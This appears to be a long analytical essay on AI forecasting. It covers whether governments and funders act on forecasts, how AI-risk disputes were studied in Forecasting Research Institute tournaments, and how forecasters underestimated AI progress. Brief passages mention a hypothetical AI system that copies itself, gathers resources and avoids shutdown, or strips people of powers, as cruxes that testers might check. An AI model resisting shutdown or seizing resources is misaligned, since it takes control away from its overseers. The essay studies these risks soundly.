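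In the last row, companies spend about as much as Mantic could have spent each year by spreading its first $4 million over two years. In a field that small, a grant for a general forecaster would have looked much better. A donor who made such a grant before the investors arrived may have made a good decision, though the same grant would be a poor one now.

The benchmark's advantage depends heavily on what the Forecasting Research Institute is about to publish. Before paying for another benchmark, the donor should ask the institute which kinds of conditional questions its benchmark will leave out.

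## Whether decision-makers act on forecasts

Better conditional forecasts are worth funding only if someone uses them to make a decision. Critics want tangible results, but these are hard to find because forecasters most want to influence decisions inside governments and AI companies, which seldom explain publicly what changed their minds.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute can show

Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says its work has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable. The institute had studied how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks, and which safeguards would help. Rosenberg also says the institute has advised senior US national security officials. Some senior officials became interested when ForecastBench results suggested that AI systems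 might soon catch up with top human forecasters. Most of the details are confidential.

The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI tests, which Rosenberg says the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired. One of the tournament's findings was that progress on existing tests had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The call cites the tournament, so outsiders can confirm that Open Philanthropy's staff knew about it, but not how much it influenced them. Because Open Philanthropy was also funding the institute, its staff had more reason than most people to read the results.

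| Claimed influence | What anyone can check | What only insiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' scaling policies | The institute's published research on AI and biological risk | Which decisions changed, and how |
| US national security officials | ForecastBench's results | Who took an interest, and whether they did anything about it |
| Open Philanthropy's call for AI tests | The call cites the tournament | How much weight the staff gave it |
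| Coefficient Giving's grants | Very little | Which grants the institute's commissioned research affected |
| Reports for policymakers | Citations in the International AI Safety Report and the AI Index | Whether any policymaker acted on the cited research |

The secrecy is not evidence of whether the advice was useful, since a security agency would keep quiet about it in either case. A donor who signed a non-disclosure agreement, as Abramovitch offered to, could ask the officials what they would have done without the forecast.

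A company could also be worse off for listening to superforecasters if they are wrong about AI. One reader of Rosenberg's reply to Abramovitch thought the institute might have made the scaling policies worse, because superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI very low, though this reader hadn't seen the confidential work either.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has published a fuller record of how it used forecasts. After the US government cut foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell (2025) collected forecasts of health aid from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own researchers and Metaculus users, and also used a large language model. Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025) reports the superforecasters' median forecast that US global health funding in fiscal year 2026 would be 65% of its 2024 level. The superforecasters expected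 actual spending to be 80% of that level. The report gives reasons for each forecast, such as an 83% reduction in the US aid agency's programmes.

The gap between those two forecasts matters because a charity would plan differently for a 35% cut than for a 20% one. GiveWell concluded that large cuts were plausible but hard to forecast with any confidence, and planned to keep collecting forecasts as one of many sources of information. The forecasts clearly reached grantmakers, but outsiders can't tell whether any grant changed as a result.

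### The spies' prediction market

Governments have much longer experience with forecasting. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which Open Philanthropy helped fund, lists fourteen US programmes that started between 1994 and 2021. It gives closing dates for eleven, and two of the other three have also closed. One of the eleven, a military research agency's market in political events, closed in 2003, the year it opened, because people objected to betting on national security. But many of the others were research projects that were always going to end, so it matters more whether anyone took over the methods that worked.

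The Intelligence Community Prediction Market is the best-studied case. It opened in 2010 on the US intelligence agencies' classified network, where people with the right clearance bet points rather than money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. One person interviewed for it guessed that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its whole life.

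The market's forecasts seem to have been good. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the numbers their authors had in mind. The market was more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell*, a reply in the same journal, disputes that conclusion. In this comparison, a vaguely written report could score badly even if its author privately held an accurate view.

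Even if the market was only as good as the reports, it would have been a useful check on them. But nobody was responsible for getting it used. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took on the market, then handed it back to the research agency that had built it. The agency decided that running a finished system was outside its remit, and funding ran out in 2020.

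The Good Judgment Project, which won the agency's public tournament, did no better at getting its forecasts used. The agencies circulated its training materials, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from such polls in a finished report.

### RAND and Cosmic Bazaar

The United States tried again with a public site. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It moved to RAND in 2024. INFER was meant to warn officials of threats, estimate risks and help them decide where to put resources.

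In December 2024, RAND (2024) described the site's achievements that year. Its forecasters estimated Russia's influence on the coming German elections for one research team. For another, they forecast China's progress in making advanced chip-making machines, so that the team could compare the forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. One government client asked about trouble spots around the world to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. These uses are all at least one step away from a decision, and RAND named no policy that had changed.

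In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to run the world's leading crowd-forecasting programme on policy questions. The programme has since closed, and RAND gives no reason on the archived site. In seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. They also wrote 183,752 explanations, about 450 per question, and an official would have struggled to use that many.

Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. Its participants included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date and how far Covid rates would fall. The site ranked people by accuracy but did not pay them. In its first year it attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied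 countries, and by November 2021 it had collected 19,000 forecasts.

Ciocca and colleagues suggested Cosmic Bazaar, Britain's forecasting platform, as a possible model for the United States because so many parts of the British government took part. Wide participation is a good sign, since officials who forecast may be more willing to trust forecasts, but it doesn't show how many ministers used them. In INFER's announcement that the two countries' platforms would share some questions, a researcher on the American side said both had already had a positive impact on policy but gave no example. The shared questions, on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, closed in January 2024. Britain doesn't seem to have published much about Cosmic Bazaar since.

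### Why officials didn't use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 current and former officials how forecasting projects could outlast their research phase, and sorted the answers by obstacle:

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible for the forecasts, and analysts gained nothing by citing them |
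| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers couldn't see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts didn't know how good the forecasts had been |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted numbers when they couldn't see the method |

All the interviewees knew the platforms, and many had worked with forecasters, so they were probably friendlier to forecasting than most officials. Even so, one former analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a real job.

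#### Questions that guide no action

One interviewee said most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but the difference would matter to an ambassador who would evacuate an embassy if the chance of an attack passed 30%, though not to one who would leave only above 60%. Before writing a question, forecasters can ask the official what they would do at different probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends a formal process for this, in which staff turn a policy question into measurable ones and then check that the answers would still matter to the policy.

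A relevant forecast can still fail to reach decision-makers. Public health experts told Ciocca and colleagues that they were fairly confident of predicting outbreaks but had difficulty getting the predictions across to officials.

#### Missing explanations

The 8% figure for lack of transparency probably understates this problem. When asked what should accompany a forecast in an intelligence report, most interviewees wanted to know how the platform worked, and others asked who had taken part or what the evidence was. One interviewee said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but Samotin and colleagues counted that comment under lack of interest.

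Forecasts from prediction markets are especially hard to explain. US intelligence standards ask analysts to state how confident they are in their evidence as well as how likely an event is. As the Lowy Institute points out, nobody can attach such a confidence level to a market price, because a trader may be acting on inside information or on social media sentiment.

Officials interpret verbal probabilities differently. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%, and most officials said they would prefer percentages. But a former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalled that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the official probability scale, and thought an email or phone call to the customer was often the best intelligence work. Even an accurate forecast on a website can't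 easily match the influence of a call from a trusted colleague.

#### Institutional incentives

A prediction market gives a junior analyst's bet the same standing as a senior analyst's, which can threaten people who have built careers on their expertise. It also leaves a record of who was wrong. Similarly, if a published forecast shows that a company executive's favourite project will probably fail, the executive is embarrassed, while the shareholders get most of the benefit of the forecast.

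Several interviewees thought one powerful supporter could overcome much of this. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to supply it. One interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts changing senior officials' decisions would do more than any study of accuracy.

Another remedy is to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of the interviewees supported this. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality. Even so, the rule would prevent analysts from citing the crowd only when it agreed with them.

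### Do probabilities change what people do?

Ordinary people often ignore probabilities too. Samotin and colleagues cite a prominent study in which telling homeowners their risk of flooding had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance. Many patients also respond little to the odds that a treatment will help or harm them. Irrelevance can't fully explain these cases, since the homeowners had a house at stake and an obvious way to protect it.

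Making forecasts may change people more than receiving them. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. AI can also help people forecast. Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and others found that people made more accurate forecasts with help from GPT-4, even when it had only been prompted to follow superforecasters' rules.

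These findings are encouraging, but they concern judgments rather than choices like the one in the flood study. An official may judge more accurately whether a ceasefire will hold and still recommend the same policy because the minister has already promised it.

### What AI forecasters could change

AI forecasters remove some of the obstacles that stopped the older platforms. They are quick and cheap, they explain their forecasts, and analysts can ask them about the exact options under discussion. Rosenberg says decision-makers particularly want to give the AI confidential documents, which a public crowd could never see.

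Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that people may accept a number from an AI that they would reject from a person. A human who gives a candidate an 11% chance can sound falsely precise, but people already imagine that AI thinks in such numbers. A well-known AI forecaster could also build a reputation that everyone can draw on, whereas someone who cites a human superforecaster now must first explain what a superforecaster is.

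His doubts are at least as strong. Governments already adopt policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and they might ignore an AI forecaster too. He also sees clever people on social media, including people who build or invest in chatbots, repeat claims that they could correct by briefly asking a chatbot. In his more hopeful scenario, people may get used to relying on AI systems over a period of years if the systems keep making good calls on important events.

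Making forecasts cheaper and faster could make them easier to ignore. A ministry has some reason to read a forecast that took three weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If a new one takes five minutes, a minister's adviser can keep rewording the question until the answer suits the minister. The ministry could prevent this by logging every question its staff ask.

Long explanations don't suit every reader either. A competition run by the Swift Centre tried to turn forecasts on five AI scenarios into advice officials could use. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes its intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Entrants had to use a four-page template. An AI forecaster could presumably write to that length, but somebody has to know that the official needs four pages rather than 212 sources.

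Harford, like the Founders Pledge staff member, worries that officials who get a forecast from a machine will miss the thinking that goes into making one. Officials could partly address this by writing down their own probability before comparing it with the AI's. If an official's estimate is 60% and the system's is 15%, the official has a specific disagreement to investigate. This takes a few minutes, so it can't replace a day's workshop, but officials could do it for most decisions, which never get a workshop.

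Few government agencies, if any, seem to have publicly credited an AI forecaster with changing a decision. The nearest British case is a system for analysing supply chains. The Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* reports that the system's team won a government award for informing major policy decisions and saving millions. The system isn't a general forecaster, but the case suggests that officials will use AI analysis when a team inside government builds it around their work.

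Some military commands may have trusted a forecaster without a good enough record. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026), which draws on the work of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised the possibility that a company had overstated its ability to predict world events. A ministry can guard against this by making sellers forecast a few hundred of the ministry's own questions before it signs a contract.

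RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still see forecasting as a supplement. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, they recommend that agencies fit forecasts into the methods analysts already use. This would give the forecasts a place in reports that officials already read.

### When it is reasonable to set a forecast aside

Alexander's reaction shows how hard it can be to act on a forecast, even for somebody who likes forecasting. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment when he saw these forecasts, but they didn't change his mind.

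A project with a low probability of success can still be a good idea. Someone deciding whether to fund the campaign for a treaty needs to know how much the campaign raises the chance of getting one. If the forecasts are based on the campaign continuing at its present size, and the campaign can't make a treaty less likely, it adds at most 1 percentage point to that chance by FutureSearch's estimate and 2.2 by Preseen's.

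Suppose a treaty would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the risk by at most 0.1 points on the lower forecast and 0.22 on the higher one. If the same money could reduce the risk by 0.15 points in some other way, the campaign would be a worse use of it on the lower forecast but might be a better one on the higher forecast. A small difference between the two systems' forecasts could therefore decide where the money goes.

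Alexander thought the question was too unusual for the systems, and also pointed out that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. These are good reasons to doubt the numbers, but they don't show how far off the numbers are or in which direction. The forecasters are known to underestimate AI progress, but that doesn't show which way they would be wrong about a treaty, which depends mainly on what two governments do.

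The mistake could still affect the treaty forecast, because governments might agree to more if AI alarmed them. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance that AI soon becomes that alarming. It puts the chance of a treaty at 8% if this happens and 0.3% if it doesn't:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 1.1%

Someone who thinks alarming progress is 60% likely, but accepts the system's other two numbers, should expect

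0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 4.9%

With these invented numbers, adjusting for a large disagreement about AI progress makes the treaty more than four times as likely, though still very unlikely. Alexander could run this calculation with real forecasts for a few dollars. That would be better than rejecting the whole answer, because it keeps the system's estimates about diplomacy and replaces only the part he has reason to distrust.

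The wording of the question also matters. Alexander asked about a demanding outcome, a treaty with cryptographic checks on data centres. A campaign that failed to get it might still bring about a weaker agreement or regular talks. Supporters who would count those as successes should ask for forecasts of them as well.

Decision-makers can most easily defend setting a forecast aside when their reason would apply equally to a forecast they welcomed. Alexander's movement would probably have quoted the systems if they had forecast 40%, although the question would have been just as unusual. Before seeing a system's answers, decision-makers can decide which kinds of question to trust it on. They can also write down a rival probability to score later.

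Supporters of the treaty could also ask the systems about steps that would have to come first, such as whether the two governments will hold official talks on inspecting data centres within the next year. The systems have a good record on forecasts of that range. If they also gave the talks a very low chance, and the year passed without any, supporters would have a much weaker excuse for ignoring the longer-range forecast.

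## Whether disagreements about AI are factual enough for forecasts to settle

Supporters of a treaty to slow AI down can check a forecast about official talks within a year. They can't test most of the argument over slowing down that quickly, and some of it isn't about facts. Forethought hopes that rivals who trust the same AI forecaster will at least start from a shared estimate, but that helps only if their disagreement is about the estimate.

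### Sorting one dispute

Some people want AI companies to slow down work on their most capable models, and others want them to carry on. They can disagree about five kinds of thing:

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What a forecast can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that people will know soon | Will testers find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030? | Give a probability that everyone can check in 2030 |
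| Facts that people will know only much later | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Give a probability that nobody can score in time |
| Effects of policies | Would a slowdown in the US reduce the danger, or let a less careful country take the lead? | Give a causal estimate, which is hard to test |
| Values | How many delayed cures is a slightly lower risk of extinction worth? | Sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant |
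| Interests | Who would lose money or power? | Estimate the losses |

Suppose a two-year slowdown in AI development would delay medical advances that would have saved 20 million people, but would also make human extinction 0.1 percentage points less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 8 million lives on average. Someone who counts only people alive today would oppose the slowdown, while someone who also counts everyone who might be born later would probably support it. If a better forecast put the reduction at a full percentage point, or 80 million lives, both would support the slowdown despite their different values.

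Forecasts are less useful for settling disagreements that come from conflicting interests. A chip maker that would lose $5 billion in sales if AI development slowed can accept every number in a forecast and still lobby against the slowdown. A forecast could help estimate how much compensation the company would want, but someone would still have to pay it.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether discussion could lead people to agree on long-run facts. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, explained them to teammates and revised them. The institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted others' forecasts.

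The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

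Some participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by the time it came. Another had wanted to set up calls because they doubted that comment threads would work for such a complicated subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence they were right all along when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but it could also reflect an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

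The general public's estimates of extinction risk also fell about a millionfold when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates for AI.

### Eight weeks looking for a crux

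In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this study of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the unworried group were superforecasters.

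Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would resolve by 2030.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the remaining disagreement was not due to misunderstanding.

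One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

#### Why a good question may not bring people together

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Imagine that a worried person puts the risk at 25% and an unworried person puts it at 1%, so they are 24 points apart. Both would be more worried if METR found the dangerous abilities. These invented numbers show how far apart they would be afterwards:

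| How likely they think the finding is | Result | Worried person's estimate | Unworried person's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 40% | METR finds the abilities | 34% | 2.2% | 31.8 |
| Both say 40% | METR doesn't | 19% | 0.2% | 18.8 |
| Worried person says 80%, unworried person 10% | METR finds the abilities | 30% | 8.2% | 21.8 |
| Worried person says 80%, unworried person 10% | METR doesn't | 5% | 0.2% | 4.8 |

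When both give the finding a 40% chance, the gap they should expect afterwards is 0.4 × 31.8 + 0.6 × 18.8, which is 24 points again. In general, if both give an event the same probability p, then

p × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p) × (a₀ − b₀) = a − b

where a and b are their present estimates of the risk, a₁ and b₁ are their estimates if the event happens, and a₀ and b₀ are their estimates if it doesn't. The expected gap stays the same because a consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried, or less, on average. When the two disagree about how likely the finding is, either result can bring them closer, because one of them will be more surprised than the other.

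A forecast that everybody already accepts will not, on average, reduce a disagreement about something else. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction. Scoring the forecasts they agreed on would have shown how well they predicted test results, but it couldn't have been expected to reduce their disagreement about extinction.

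#### Where they really differed

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the unworried group giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They were also close on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, which the unworried group gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the unworried group's was 2450.

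The unworried participants tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about why the worried group trusted long, complicated arguments about the future. One wondered whether the group trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought the group's position required them, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. The first reader answered that such arguments are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. Forecasters could test that claim by scoring such arguments on other subjects,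 which would be more useful than more debate about AI.

Some of the disagreement may also matter less than it seems. Many of the unworried participants thought their own forecasts were alarmingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. That is reasonable for precautions that require little sacrifice. The probability still matters for a slowdown that would require a large one, since a policy that removes a tenth of the risk would lower a 25% risk by 2.5 percentage points and a 1% risk by 0.1.

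There were only 22 participants, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled opinions might change their minds more easily.

### Searching for better questions

If the usual forecasting questions don't change minds, researchers could look for questions that would. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate substantially. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

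McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by how informative they were, with 100% being as informative as learning whether AI would cause extinction. The score accounts for the event's probability, so an event that would matter greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, but they were still not very informative. The best interview question was whether AI systems would take important powers away from people, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the sites.

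As in the adversarial collaboration, experts and superforecasters wanted different evidence. Experts were more interested in whether developers had managed to make advanced AI do what they intended, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. This makes forecasts harder to use as an early warning, because evidence of concrete harm arrives only after the harm has happened. A laboratory test that finds a dangerous ability is a better crux because it can change sceptics' minds before anyone gets hurt.

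The interviews and forecasts took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to write or filter the questions. Once AI forecasters get better at conditional forecasts, they could test thousands of candidate questions. But the answer to a question might greatly change an AI system's forecast without changing a minister's mind, so people would still have to say in advance what would change their own minds.

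### The record on AI progress

Another way to settle a dispute is to see who has been right so far. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI, while experts had given it 24.6%.

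Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The results so far therefore give little reason to prefer either side's forecast for 2100.

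#### Recent misses

Since 2025 the institute has been running the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. It also collects forecasts from the public. One member is Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts and others with what happened:

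| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, again well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
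| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

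The mathematics forecasts were among the worst. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Top forecasters had recently put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Problem that year at 5%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

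#### One mistake or many?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail. He reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. One possible defence is that the wrong forecasts are correlated, so a long list of them may amount to one mistake.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts and correctly gives each a 10% chance of being far too low. If the errors were independent, all ten would be far too low about once in ten billion times. If all ten depended on whether a single trend continued, it would happen about once in ten times, so it would be only weak evidence of bad forecasting.

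Todd's own errors fit this defence well. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued. He also made the mistake of expecting test scores to keep rising by the same number of points. A score that has just gone from 2% to 4% may be about to double again to 8%, but adding another two points gives a forecast of 6%.

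The defence is weaker for people who keep missing in the same direction. After a few years of underestimating AI, a well-calibrated forecaster should have adjusted enough to be about as likely to overestimate it next time. The 5% forecast for the Millennium Problems came after the misses on mathematics tests and the Mathematical Olympiad, so the forecasters already had several warnings about AI's progress in mathematics.

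Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In February 2026 they published their own assessment of it, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, a preliminary update had raised the estimate to about 75%. That is a much smaller error than predicting 2054 for an event that happens in 2026.

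#### Which facts count

People can also agree on every number and disagree about which ones matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete, based on METR's tests, with data from OpenAI and Google about AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length estimated from the tests was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that can complete a 33-hour task according to the tests would manage a one-hour task in the company's everyday research.

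Someone who judges AI by test scores will think it is ahead of most forecasts, while someone who judges it by office work may think it is far behind the boldest ones. Before these two people bet on AI progress, they need to agree on which measure would change their minds.

The panel had a similar problem when it predicted AI's forecasting ability. In February 2026 it published median dates for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The institute announced probable parity that July, so even the earliest date now looks late. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who expected AI to win soon also thought the win would mean little, because the test used old human forecasts and data-heavy questions. Good Judgment has an interest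 in that conclusion, but the panellists raised these objections months before the announcement, which makes them harder to dismiss as excuses.

#### Politics is harder

Whether a slowdown would work depends more on governments than on test scores. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI's abilities well have done much worse on politics and culture. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that AI assistants would be common by 2026. His predictions of a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines were mostly wrong. The AI 2027 scenario had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

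Nardo lists questions that now matter more, such as how the public will react to an alarming incident and whether the US and China will negotiate over AI or race. Extrapolating from past test scores won't answer them. AI forecasters have a good record on short-run political questions, so they may do better than the people Nardo criticises, but forecasting how a slowdown would change Chinese policy still requires a causal judgment.

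### Whether the misses changed anyone's mind

Some forecasters did adjust after early errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes an exercise that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on standard benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

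Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. The AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027, reported that over about three months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its programmers than give it up. Lifland moved his date by a similar amount.

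All of these people study AI closely, and they changed their minds about how fast it will improve. There is much less evidence that the misses changed anyone's mind about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe or whether companies should slow down. One reason to expect this is that participants in the adversarial collaboration didn't think progress in most AI abilities was a strong crux. A sceptic can accept that AI solved a Millennium Problem decades early and still think that killing everyone would be very hard.

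The participants did say they would learn a lot from whether their own peers became more or less worried. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it also means that a group's views can stay the same because everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

Public predictions make it easier to see who should change their mind. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* presents the main alternative to AI 2027, treating AI as a powerful technology that will take decades to transform society. According to Astral Codex Ten, they predicted that AI wouldn't greatly outperform trained humans at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The two camps may already be a little closer on persuasion. Kokotajlo had expected AI to shift people's political views by now, and says he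 was "probably just wrong about this". Shifting political views isn't quite the same as getting people to act against their own interests, but either side could turn these expectations into a question that both would accept.

### Agreeing on a method first

Once a forecast is out, people who dislike it have a reason to call the method behind it unreliable. If there are several methods, they can pick whichever one lets them keep their opinions. Finnveden therefore suggests asking people to commit to a method behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know its answers. At present, nobody knows what AI advisers will say on many controversial questions, so opponents might agree that certain methods are reliable and promise to give them significant weight.

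Finnveden gives the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost, as an example of a forecaster that both sides can trust. In a survey, more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. Even with these forecasts, politicians still disagree about the budget and sometimes vote for bills that the office expects to be expensive.

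A company could also try to get out of an agreement about AI once a forecast goes against it. Suppose a company and a regulator agree in January to use a particular AI forecaster. The company will delay the release of its next model by three months if the forecaster gives more than a 5% chance that the model will contribute to a serious cyberattack within a year. In June the forecast is 8%, and the delay would cost the company $500 million. The company now has a strong incentive to look for a flaw in the agreement's wording. The agreement will hold only if breaking it would cost the company more than the delay, for example through a fine or the loss of customers' trust.

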